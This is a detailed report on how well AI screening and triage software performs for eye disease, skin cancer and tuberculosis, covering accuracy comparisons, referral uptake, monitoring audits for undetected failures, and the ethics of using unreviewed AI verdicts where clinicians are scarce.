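Products can give different results even when they analyse identical photographs. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Drinkwater, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three products on 188 images of 94 people, about 70% of them First Nations people, in the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia. Two ophthalmologists graded the images, and a retinal specialist settled their disagreements.

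| Product | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Unreadable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARDA | 100% (91–100) | 94.8% (90–97) | 4 |
| RetCAD | 97.4% (87–99.5) | 97.0% (93–99) | 9 |
| SELENA+ | 91.7% (78–97) | 80.8% (73–87) | 24 |

Only 39 images showed referable disease, so the differences in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. The difference in specificity is clearer. If a clinic referred everyone whose image SELENA+ could not read, it would refer about a quarter of the people without referable disease.

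Drinkwater and colleagues suggest that SELENA+ may have done worse because its training images came largely from Chinese patients. But poor performance on First Nations people cannot explain the result, because specificity was higher for them (90%) than for other Australians (67%).

A much larger comparison in London tested eight products on 201,438 screening visits. Retinal Physician reports that the products detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative disease, while human graders detected 96.4%. The products wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no retinopathy. A product with a 61.4% false-positive rate would be useless in a district with few ophthalmologists, even though it might miss very little disease.

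*Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, from the International Centre for Eye Health in London, also reports meaningful differences in accuracy and practicality among four commercial products compared in Tanzania. A clinic that buys a different product therefore can't rely on ARDA's results.

### Was a human still checking?

| Where | Who else looked? |
|---|---|
| US trial of IDx-DR | Expert graders read separate photographs of almost all participants |
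| Zambia | Specialists graded the images, and the software did not guide care |
| Thailand | A regional retinal specialist read every image |
| Southern India, hospitals | An ophthalmologist examined every patient |
| Southern India, vision centres | An ophthalmologist reviewed cases remotely |
| Southern India, diabetes clinics | No routine examination, only photographs and ARDA |
| Punjab | Two human graders read every image |
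| Western Australia | An on-call doctor reviewed images if the screener was not a clinician |

Only the diabetes clinics in southern India come close to unreviewed use, but the main results combine their data with data from the other sites. The software analysed the same kind of image whether or not an ophthalmologist was present, so its accuracy might be similar at all three. However, an ophthalmologist in a hospital could catch a missed case the same day, while a patient at a diabetes clinic might wait until the next screening.

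IDx-DR and the other products cleared in the United States can work without a human reviewer, but clinics seem to have used them rarely at first. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million US patients, which recorded only 3,440 uses of the billing code for AI eye screening between 2019 and 2023.

### Do flagged people reach an eye clinic?

In the Punjab study, the health centre referred 64 people, and staff reached 28 of them by phone. Only nine had gone for a follow-up visit. Five of the nine had gone to places with no eye care services, one had received laser treatment, and a doctor had advised another to have injections. Eleven people said they had not gone because it was harvest season, and others lacked time, money or family support. Some of the 36 people whom staff could not reach may also have gone, but the software's accuracy made little difference to most of those they did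 reach.

Giving people their results faster can increase attendance after referral. In Rwanda's RAIDERS trial, software screened 827 people and flagged 275, whom the researchers randomised to an immediate or delayed result. The delayed group waited three to five days, then got a text message and phone calls. Attendance was 51.5% in the immediate group and 39.6% in the delayed group. That is about one extra visit for every eight people referred, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

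The software had flagged everyone in both groups, so the trial tested the speed of the result, not the software's accuracy. Some of the extra visits also resulted from false alarms. Sobhi, Sadeghi-Bazargani and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* that the software had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. With a third of patients flagged, those figures imply that about a third of the people referred did not have referable disease.

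Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined RAIDERS with five other studies from the United States, China and Thailand. Patients were 1.9 times as likely to attend a referral appointment after AI screening (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0), but the team rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Several programmes also added reminders, scheduling calls or counselling.

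The largest improvements came from US clinics that had previously sent everyone with diabetes to a specialist. In a trial with young people, 16 of the 25 whom the software flagged saw a specialist (64%), compared with 18 of the 83 who got a routine referral (22%). Almost the same number saw a specialist in each group. The software mainly helped by examining everyone in its group and identifying who most needed to go.

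Cleland's Tanzanian trial, with 2,364 participants, has a more useful outcome than RAIDERS. It measures how many people with confirmed referable disease reach the eye clinic within eight weeks, so visits by healthy people don't count as successes. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the AI group also got counselling in person, while the other group got it by phone with the delayed result. The trial therefore cannot show how much of any benefit comes from counselling people in person.

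The results appeared in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2026. ICEH's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that Tanzania's Ministry of Health, which collaborated on the trial, has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions.

Attendance may matter more than further improvements in accuracy. The table estimates how many of 100 people with sight-threatening disease would reach a specialist, based on the sensitivities from Thailand and the attendance rates from Rwanda. The estimates are rough because the figures come from different countries.

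| | 39.6% attend | 51.5% attend |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' sensitivity (84.8%) | 34 | 44 |
| Software's sensitivity (91.4%) | 36 | 47 |

Two or three more people reach a specialist because of the software's higher sensitivity, and 10 or 11 more because of the higher attendance rate. Even in the best case, more than half of the people with sight-threatening disease would not see one.

### Has it saved anyone's sight?

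None of these studies measured whether patients kept their sight. A patient who attends still needs a correct diagnosis and treatment before the damage becomes permanent. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the Thai study, Yuan and Lee (2022) warn that poorer countries may lack the specialists to treat the patients screening finds. If a clinic has a six-month queue, more referrals could delay treatment for patients with the worst disease.

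Screening can reasonably be expected to bring some benefit where treatment is available. Brant and colleagues report that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, and that laser treatment and injections greatly reduce this risk. England began a national screening programme in 2003, and by 2009–10 diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there. But human graders read those images, nearly everyone could get treatment, and better diabetes care may also have contributed.

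A trial could measure sight directly, but it would need many participants and several years of follow-up because only a few per cent of people screened have severe or proliferative disease. A quicker measure would be the share of people with sight-threatening disease who complete treatment within a set time. The denominator would include people the software missed, those who never attended and those the clinic could not treat.

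### What carries over to skin and the cervix?

The Indian sample contained 398 people with sight-threatening disease, about 10% of those with readable images. At the illustrative prevalence of 0.5%, an equally large sample of skin photographs would include only about 23 cancers, too few to show that a system rarely misses them.

A missed case is also more dangerous in some diseases than in others. Diabetic retinopathy and cervical precancer usually develop over years, so a later screening can often catch what an earlier one missed, but a melanoma can spread before the next annual visit. Cervical screening also resembles eye screening in that programmes can use a dedicated camera, as PAVE did.

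In the London comparison, each product's accuracy typically varied by less than 2% across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. The results by ethnic group can't be applied to photographs of skin, because skin pigment can hide redness. Pigment at the back of the eye also varies between people, but it does not alter the signs of retinopathy in this way.

As with eye screening software, skin and cervical products probably differ from one another, because they also depend heavily on their training images and threshold. Getting people to a specialist is probably difficult there too, although some cervical programmes can avoid this problem by treating precancer at the screening visit.

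## How would anyone notice that it had begun to fail?

Most of the eye programmes could count the cases their software missed because specialists had graded the same photographs. A reviewer protects individual patients and also gives the service correct answers to check its software against. Without a reviewer, specialists find out whether someone is ill only if the software flags that person. If a new phone or an update doubled the number of missed cases, the clinic's own records might look much the same as before.

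### Why unchecked software looks accurate

Verification bias arises when a test's result affects who gets a confirmed diagnosis. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented example of 500 people scanned for cancer.

| Invented example | People scanned | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy |
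|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan flagged 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. After correction, the scan flagged an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. In unreviewed triage, almost nobody with a negative result gets a biopsy, so even those five missed cancers would go unfound and the sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

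The effect can be as large with real patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's software on mammograms (breast X-rays) from 115,973 women in the UK. The software flagged 91% of the cancers found at that screening, but 54% of all those found then or over the next 39 months. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the screening, so the software could not have caught them all. But a service that never followed up the women it cleared would know only the 91% figure.

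Checking cleared people with a weaker test solves only part of the problem. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, sensitivity and specificity both come out too high when flagged people get a better reference test than cleared people. DERM's figures have this weakness because most of the harmless lesions were not biopsied.

### How many people would an audit need?

The formula that tuberculosis programmes can use to plan a threshold study also gives the size of an audit. To estimate a sensitivity of about 95% to within 5 percentage points, an audit needs about 73 people with the disease (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.05²). To find that many, it would have to include about 1,220 people at a prevalence of 6%, or 14,600 at 0.5%. All of them would need a reliable diagnosis, whatever the software's result.

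Flagged people get a diagnosis anyway, so a service could save work by using those diagnoses and auditing only the people it clears. But the audit would turn up few misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 people at 0.5% prevalence, only about one cleared person in 2,900 has the disease. A dermatologist who reviewed 100 cleared people a week would come across a missed cancer about every seven months.

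NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) describes an audit for hospitals that use DERM without second reads. In each cycle, dermatologists would review 660 lesions that the software had cleared, from about 570 patients, as if it had flagged them. The audit is meant to detect a fall in the negative predictive value for melanoma from 99.8% to below 99%. A simulation estimated the average number of days it would take to detect three larger falls.

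| Time between audits | Days to detect a fall to 96% | Days to detect a fall to 97% | Days to detect a fall to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45 | 48 | 109 |
| 4 months | 64 | 74 | 174 |
| 6 months | 122 | 152 | 280 |

Even falls this small would be disastrous. About 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas. If the software clears half of all lesions, a negative predictive value of 99% means that it misses about 20% of melanomas, and 98% means that it misses about 40%. The simulated test would raise the alarm only after dermatologists found about 13 melanomas among the 660 lesions, when one or two would be normal. A hospital should investigate long before the count reaches 13.

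The 99% standard would not work in a village clinic where the prevalence is 0.5%, because software that cleared everybody would still meet it and never set off the alarm.

### Where to look for missed cases

Missed cases are probably most common just below the referral threshold, so an audit can find more of them by concentrating there. The service must then reweight the results, because it has checked some groups more heavily than others. Each person audited counts for:

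weight = people in the group ÷ people audited in the group

Suppose a national programme screens 100,000 people, of whom 500 (0.5%) have the disease. The software flags 475 of those 500 and clears about 72,500 people, including the 25 it missed.

| Invented audit of cleared people | People | Audited | Weight | Disease found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the threshold | 7,000 | 1,400 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
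| Lower scores | 65,500 | 1,310 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 475 ÷ (475 + 20), or 96%. Without the weights it would be 99%. A random sample of the same size would probably have found only one missed case.

However, a single case in the low-score group would have added 50 estimated misses and cut the estimate to 87%. Cronin and Vickers warn about this instability. In their simulations, a study that screened 5,000 people and verified 10% of them was about as precise as one that screened 100 and verified them all. The weights also work only if the service chose people for the audit by their scores. If the audit consists of patients who came back because they were worried, it will contain too many missed cases, and no simple weight can correct that.

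A sensible audit takes most of its sample from patients who scored just below the threshold and the rest at random from everyone else, and investigates every miss in the random part individually. The random part is needed because the software can be wrong even when a score is far from the threshold. For example, a cancer that is not on the model's list of conditions may get a very low score.

### Signals that need no diagnosis

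A service can also watch for changes in the software's inputs and outputs, which costs little and gives results within days or weeks.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | A new software version, camera or mix of patients | Whether the new scores are less accurate |
| Referral rate | A threshold that no longer suits the scores | More misses of a rare disease |
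| Share of images rejected | A dirty lens, poor light or untrained staff | Wrong answers for images that pass |
| Phone model and software version | An unapproved phone or update | A wrong lens attachment or a dim room |

The Lunit update tested in Vietnam raised scores and referrals, but an update that lowers them is more dangerous. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three versions of CAD4TB on chest X-rays from 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis.

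| Version | Median score | Referred at a threshold of 40 | Confirmed cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 27.0% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 35 | 45.9% | 11.1% |
| 7 | 11 | 10.3% | 33.3% |

The three versions were about equally good at telling sick people from healthy ones, but they used the scale differently. A clinic that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold would miss three times as many cases. Its referrals would also fall by more than three-quarters, which any manager who checked the numbers would notice. The true miss rates were probably higher, because people without symptoms gave sputum only if their X-ray looked abnormal or version 5 had scored it above 25.

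The referral rate also revealed a problem in Kelly and colleagues' study. In 2023 the team ran the mammography software at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. The software flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the software's threshold using images from 2016, and after about two weeks they chose a new one. The software's rates then fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the figures varied so much from week to week that a slow change would have been hard to see.

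A rare disease barely affects the referral rate. If the software in the 10,000-person example began missing half the cancers instead of 5%, its referral rate would fall only from 27.3% to 27.1%.

The referral rate can also change because the software has improved. DERM's maker updated it in April 2022 so that it would clear more harmless lesions. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), which the company funded, the share of assessed patients whom DERM proposed to discharge rose from 27% to 41% in Birmingham and from 18% to 25% in West Suffolk. A fault that made DERM miss cancers could have produced the same rise. It is some reassurance that, among patients DERM would have discharged, second reads led to the discovery of 12 cancers before the update and none afterwards.

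Even this evidence was incomplete. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary with the same title, noted that recorded cancers had fallen from 15.9% to 8.0% of referrals in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. They suspected that many cancers were missing from the later data. In their *Response*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) attributed the fall largely to patients still waiting for biopsy results and accepted that more missed cancers might emerge. Any recent count of missed cases will probably be too low for the same reason.

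Equipment logs also have gaps. A routine audit of DERM found that staff had taken a few images with an unapproved dermoscope. An image file usually records the phone model but not the attached lens, so someone has to look at the pictures or visit the clinic to check the lens.

Statistical tests can detect subtler changes by comparing new images with old ones. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Their method detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the X-ray model's overall accuracy on its usual 14 findings stayed stable. When they artificially raised the share of men, 4,000 images were enough to detect a 40% increase, but 500 were not. A clinic that takes 20 photographs a day would need 200 working days to collect 4,000.

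An alarm from such a test still needs interpretation because many changes do little harm, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore recommends testing separately for a change in the data and a fall in performance. Testing for a fall in performance requires knowing patients' true diagnoses.

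Some researchers hope to avoid that need by estimating accuracy from the model's confidence. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjusted the confidence separately for each category and tested the method on skin lesions and two sets of everyday images. Its estimates of sensitivity were still wrong by an average of 15 percentage points, so it could easily miss a fall from 95% to 85%.

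### Who can switch it off?

A warning protects patients only if someone has the authority and a reason to act on it. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) makes Skin Analytics responsible for ensuring that data on DERM are collected and analysed. These data cover DERM's accuracy, cases where its assessment differs from a clinician's, and lesions it could not assess. NICE checks after six months that agreements are in place, then reviews progress every year. The company must report new safety concerns and major software changes as soon as possible.

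NICE can withdraw its guidance if the data are late or unlikely to fill the gaps. This gives the company a strong reason to collect evidence, but it does not set a number of missed cancers that would end unreviewed use. NHS England's paper recommends that hospitals and the manufacturer agree in advance how to respond to a fall in performance. They could audit more often, re-examine earlier cases or bring back second reads for everyone.

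A stopping rule is easiest to write where the disease is common. Suppose 10% of the patients in an eye programme have the disease, and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Every three months, a remote grader checks 500 randomly chosen patients the software has cleared, and should find about six with the disease. The programme could agree to return to human review if the grader finds 12 or more.

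| True sensitivity | Expected misses among 500 cleared patients | Chance of stopping at each audit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2% |
| 80% | 12 | about 50% |
| 70% | 18 | 94% |

NHS consultants take an average of seven minutes to review a skin lesion remotely, so 500 reviews every three months would take about 58 hours. The reviewer will also miss some disease, and cannot see anything the photograph leaves out.

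The rule would not work for skin cancer at a prevalence of 0.5%, because even if sensitivity fell to 70%, the grader would expect to find only one missed cancer among 500 cleared people.

The person who can stop the software should not work for the company that sells it. The service also needs a plan for patients the software has already cleared, so it needs to keep their photographs and contact details. If an audit finds a fault that began in March, somebody has to review the photographs taken since then and call patients back.

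### What could a poorer service copy?

Almost any service could record the software version, phone model, score and result for every patient, and compare referral and rejection rates each week. It could also set fixed dates for checking progress, as NICE does, and follow NHS England's advice to agree on a response before anything goes wrong.

The clinic or a national office could quickly test each update by running the old and new versions on a stored set of local photographs with confirmed diagnoses before using the new one on patients. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with 12,890 images in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* and found that new versions of CAD4TB and qXR outperformed the old ones. Fehr's team found no clear improvement in CAD4TB in South Africa, so a good result elsewhere does not replace a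 local test. A stored set cannot reveal changes in patients, lighting or cameras.

Remote grading is affordable if many clinics share it, as they did in southern India, where ophthalmologists regraded less than 1% of patients' images. A single clinic would have too few cases to learn much, so a national programme should pool the results and pay for the grading. The audit budget has to cover diagnosis as well as grading. NHS England's paper estimates that each audit of 660 lesions costs £38,301, because some patients need appointments and biopsies.

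Linking results to medical records is harder to copy elsewhere. England has a national cancer registry that could show whether someone DERM cleared later developed melanoma. Where there is no registry, a programme could ask the few hospitals that treat the disease to record whether each new patient had an earlier negative result. This would miss people who never reached a hospital and could take years to reveal a problem. Eye programmes can find problems sooner, because advanced disease at one annual screening suggests that the software may have missed something at the previous one.

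Patients can report errors if they know how. One English hospital planned to text people six months after discharge to ask whether they still had concerns. A service with less money could print a phone number on the result slip, but it could not rely on calls or texts alone, since staff in the Punjab eye study reached fewer than half of the people they tried to phone. Community health workers could visit a small random sample of cleared patients and photograph the same eye or lesion again.

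## Is an unreviewed verdict better than no service at all?

A clinic that cannot pay for audits, remote graders or call-backs may still have many patients and no doctor. Some people argue that it should use the software anyway, because its patients would otherwise get nothing. Whether this is right depends on what patients do after each result and whether they could get care another way.

### The case for going ahead

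Many people have no clinician available to review their images. South Africa had about 11 radiologists per million people in 2022, compared with a European average of 127 (Pillay, 2025, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for South African healthcare*). Du Crest reports that an estimated 70% of people with chronic skin diseases worldwide get no professional care. If a clinician had to check every image, many of these people could not use the software.

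The radiologist Saurabh Jha argued in 2019 that where radiologists are scarce, "AI would be functioning as the absent radiologist", but that in the United States it would add only a little to what radiologists already do (Radiology Business' *In radiologist-rich US, AI’s usefulness as triage tool would be challenging, minimal*).

Developers make a similar case. Chestify, whose software flags signs of tuberculosis and pneumonia on X-rays, reports that it cut turnaround times by about 40% across 25 health facilities, according to Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI to fill the global health care* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the software missed disease. Vota (2025) goes further in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, arguing that withholding generative AI from poorer countries will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving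 treatment. Vota cites a Microsoft system with four times the diagnostic accuracy of physicians, but that result doesn't show how well any system sorts photographs in a village clinic.

Human checks are often poor too, as the eye examinations cited in the IDx-DR trial showed. Dermatologists with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience correctly diagnosed 74.2% of skin lesions, compared with 72.2% for an AI model (McNulty, 2026, *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*). A village nurse would probably be less accurate than either.

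The ethical question predates AI triage. *Quality of care* asks whether doctors in remote African villages should treat fever by the same guidelines as North American medical centres, and notes that some people accept less effective care when the alternative is none. Ferlito and Mertes (2026), in *Is Digital Healthcare Better Than None?*, trace one defence of this view to Solomon Benatar's work on clinical trials in developing countries. The argument is that nobody can have a duty to provide impossible care, so a service should have to improve on what people have now, but not match the best care elsewhere. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* adds that software in a rich country may replace staff who already do the job well, which is much less of a concern where there is no money to hire any.

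### The case against

A wrong all-clear can leave somebody worse off than no test. A woman who was going to go to the hospital about a changing mole may stay at home if her phone wrongly labels it benign. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* accepts that poor care may be worse than none, and argues that patients have a claim to medical AI only where it significantly improves their outcomes.

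A correct referral can also fail to get a patient treated. Du Crest warns that even a good diagnosis has little effect if the pharmacy has run out of the medicine or the patient cannot afford it. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* describes a "dangerous mismatch" between the benefits people imagine from AI and the actual state of health systems.

Ferlito and Mertes, bioethicists at Ghent University, worry most that a service introduced as a stopgap may become permanent and give governments an excuse not to build clinics, leaving poor countries with a lower standard of care. One of their examples is a telephone health line in Malawi, which began as a donor's pilot, grew during the COVID-19 pandemic and became part of the national health system. This is weak evidence of harm, since a hotline that continues after its pilot could equally be a success. Their other examples suggest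 the opposite danger, that the service will disappear. Most of Malawi's mobile health pilots between 2010 and 2017 never expanded, and by 2012 Uganda had so many uncoordinated projects that it imposed a moratorium.

They prefer to make approval conditional on continued evaluation and a commitment to replace tools that work poorly. They oppose a ban, which they say would unjustly deny people immediate benefits.

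In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that autonomous software was far from safe enough to replace radiologists, as Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They pointed to differences in equipment between hospitals and the lack of a way to ensure that software keeps working. Both problems are at least as serious in a village. They also wanted proof that software is as safe as the physicians it replaces, but a village clinic may not have a physician.

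Health workers in the countries concerned seem to hold a mixture of these views. In *Nteasee* (2024), a study of opinion in several African countries, a doctor from Kenya expected AI to bring quicker diagnoses and fewer deaths where there are few doctors. Participants also stressed that AI should support a country's doctors, not replace them. Someone could consistently accept unreviewed triage in a village with no doctor but oppose using it as a reason not to hire one.

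### When does a service help the sick?

The argument turns on four quantities:

- *b*, the share of sick people who would reach care without the service
- *s*, the software's sensitivity
- *f*, the share of correctly flagged people who follow through and reach care
- *r*, the fall in care-seeking after a wrong all-clear (at 0.5, half of those who would have gone stay at home)

With the service, the share of sick people who reach care is:

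*s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *b* × (1 − *r*)

The service helps the sick, as a group, if this is greater than *b*. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Good software, better follow-up | Weak software, worse follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reach care unaided (*b*) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity (*s*) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Follow-through (*f*) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fall in care-seeking (*r*) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flagged and reach care | 0.450 | 0.24 |
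| Missed but reach care anyway | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| Total who reach care | 0.465 | 0.30 |

The good software brings an extra 16 or 17 of every 100 sick people to care. The weak software makes no difference to the total, although it finds 60% of the disease. Rearranging the formula shows why:

change = *s* × (*f* − *b*) − (1 − *s*) × *b* × *r*

With the weak software, 6 in every 100 people reach care only because of a correct alarm, and another 6 stay at home because of a wrong all-clear.

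False reassurance can keep people from care only if they would otherwise have reached it. If nobody would reach care without the software, even weak software helps, as long as some of the people it flags get treatment. The table shows how this changes as access improves, assuming a correct alarm raises attendance by 10 percentage points and *r* is still 0.5.

| Reach care unaided | Change per 1,000 sick people, sensitivity 90% | Change per 1,000 sick people, sensitivity 60% |
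|---|---|---|
| 10% | +85 | +40 |
| 30% | +75 | 0 |
| 80% | +50 | −100 |

The argument that an unreviewed verdict is better than nothing can justify weak software in a remote district with no other service, but it is a bad argument for the same software in a city where patients can see a clinician.

The formula assumes that the service photographs every sick person and gets a readable image, that the people it misses are as likely to seek care as anyone else, and that care is equally good and prompt by either route. "Reaching care" should mean getting treatment; otherwise a referral to a pharmacy with no medicine would count as a success. Trials of eye screening give some idea of *f*, which was about half among people who got an immediate result in Rwanda and much lower in Punjab.

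The fall in care-seeking, *r*, is much harder to estimate. The closest evidence comes from a Google experiment described in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026). Researchers showed 2,345 people photographs and medical histories of skin conditions and asked them to imagine the cases were their own. Some researched the case with their usual tools, such as a web search, while others used an AI that suggested three to seven possible conditions.

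Of the participants who used the AI, 23% named the condition correctly, compared with 8% of those without it. They were no better at choosing what to do next, and 30% chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would, compared with 27% of those without it. Even people who saw the dermatologists' list of diagnoses chose the right next step only 63.5% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The tool did not tell anyone they were healthy, and no participant was actually ill, so these figures may understate the effect of a definite "benign" result.

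### The cost to healthy people

The formula also leaves out people without the disease. Suppose the good software screens 10,000 people with a specificity of 80%, and half of the people it wrongly flags make the trip.

| Per 10,000 people screened | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people who reach care without the service | 300 | 15 |
| Sick people who reach care with it | 465 | about 23 |
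| Healthy people who make a needless trip | 900 | 995 |
| Needless trips per extra sick person reaching care | 5 or 6 | about 120 |

At the lower prevalence, the service is worthwhile only if getting one more sick person into care justifies about 120 wasted journeys. That might be reasonable for melanoma and a short bus ride, but would be hard to defend for a mild rash and a two-day trip.

Needless trips can also harm sick people by taking up appointments. If the specialist could see only 500 people, in order of arrival, about 170 sick people would get an appointment at 10% prevalence and about 11 at 0.5%. Both figures are lower than without the service, assuming no healthy people were using those appointments before. If many were, correct all-clears could free some appointments.

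### Remote specialists and nurses with software

A clinic that can photograph a patient with a phone can often send the picture to someone for review, so "no service at all" may be the wrong comparison. In Bagamoyo, Tanzania, local clinicians consult dermatologists in the United States by smartphone, according to Ifakara Health Institute's *INNOVATION* (2025). The two groups mostly agreed on bacterial infections and eczema but less often on fungal infections and autoimmune diseases, which can be hard to diagnose without specialist training or laboratory tests. Fungal infections made up 34% of new skin disease cases worldwide in 2019, du Crest reports, so a remote opinion could change the care of many patients, although the remote dermatologist may sometimes be wrong about these infections too.

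Human review is manageable for a small clinic. NHS consultants take seven minutes per lesion, so a clinic that photographs 20 people a day, five days a week, would need about 12 hours of a dermatologist's time each week. Software could reduce this by sending the dermatologist only some of the images. Most skin complaints can wait a day for an answer, although a patient who has walked for three hours may not be able to come back for it.

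A trained nurse using software is another option. The app that WHO tested in Kenya covers 13 neglected tropical diseases and 24 common skin conditions, and it works offline and in several languages. A nurse can also ask how long a rash has been there and whether the patient has a fever, and models do much better with such information.

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 5,811 real hospital consultations in which clinicians had photographed a patient's skin and asked dermatologists for advice. From the photographs alone, every model recognised fewer than half of the severe cases. GPT-4.1 recognised 36%, and the best of the freely available models recognised 46%. When the models also had the referring clinician's notes, the three strongest recognised roughly 55% to 72%.

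With *b* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.5 in the break-even formula, a service with 36% sensitivity helps only if more than 56% of flagged people follow through. At 60% sensitivity, the threshold falls to 40%.

Notes can also introduce errors. When given notes that did not suggest a diagnosis, GPT-4.1 still changed about a third of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. It corrected only about a fifth of its wrong diagnoses, but it had many more of those, so its accuracy still rose. A village health worker's notes might help less than a hospital clinician's. These models are well behind the best available in late 2026. In addition, 44% of the cases were severe, a far higher share than a village clinic would see.

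### The chatbots people already use

Many people already ask AI about their health without waiting for a clinic to offer a service. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro photographs of the 656 biopsied lesions in the DDI collection and asked for the three most likely diagnoses for each. Neither model refused to assess any of the photographs.

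| | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers for which it listed any cancer | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Harmless lesions for which it listed no cancer | 42.5% | 22.9% |
| Risk of cancer when it listed none | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Average score on cancers, skin types I–II | 1.37 | 2.10 |
| Average score on cancers, skin types III–IV | 1.45 | 2.09 |
| Average score on cancers, skin types V–VI | 0.69 | 0.65 |

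Overall, 26% of the lesions were cancer. When either of the two models listed no cancer, the risk was still 21% or 22%, so that result offered very little reassurance. Asking for three diagnoses probably produced extra false alarms, because a model can list a cancer third as a precaution.

The scores in the last three rows run from 0, if the correct diagnosis was not on the list, to 3, if it came first. Both models did much worse on cancers in the darkest skin, but there were only 48 such cancers, and the study did not check whether particular types of cancer explained the gap. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their answers. When the stated skin type was as wrong as possible, ChatGPT dropped the correct cancer from its list for ten lesions and added it for two.

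The OpenAI chatbot in Lynch's test was less accurate than the 2015 image classifier, but its mistakes on melanoma were safer. Of 30 melanomas, it correctly identified eight and called another 14 basal cell carcinoma, which would still lead to a referral. The classifier identified 13 but labelled 14 as harmless. If the first diagnosis alone decided who was referred, the chatbot would have sent home at most eight people with melanoma, and the classifier 14. Ranking triage tools by diagnostic accuracy can therefore put the less safe one first. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra.

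Judging how urgently someone needs care is a separate skill from identifying their condition. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases under 16 test conditions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies. The cases had no photographs, so the result does not show how the tool would handle a picture of a spreading infection.

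Results for children's rashes were better. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* (Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel, 2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave mostly clinically acceptable answers, though each model missed the diagnosis in at least one difficult case.

A real conversation might go better than these tests, because a chatbot can ask about symptoms. But the user chooses which photograph to send and what to ask, and nobody arranges an appointment afterwards. A clinic's triage software at least has a fixed threshold and a referral route. (The next section covers the rules for chatbots and consumer apps.)

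### What should patients agree to?

Early access programmes give experimental drugs to patients who have no alternative, before the drugs are approved. Ferlito and Mertes compare these programmes with digital health tools. The drugs have usually passed early safety trials and shown some sign of working. A clinician supervises the treatment, and patients give informed consent knowing that the drug is experimental.

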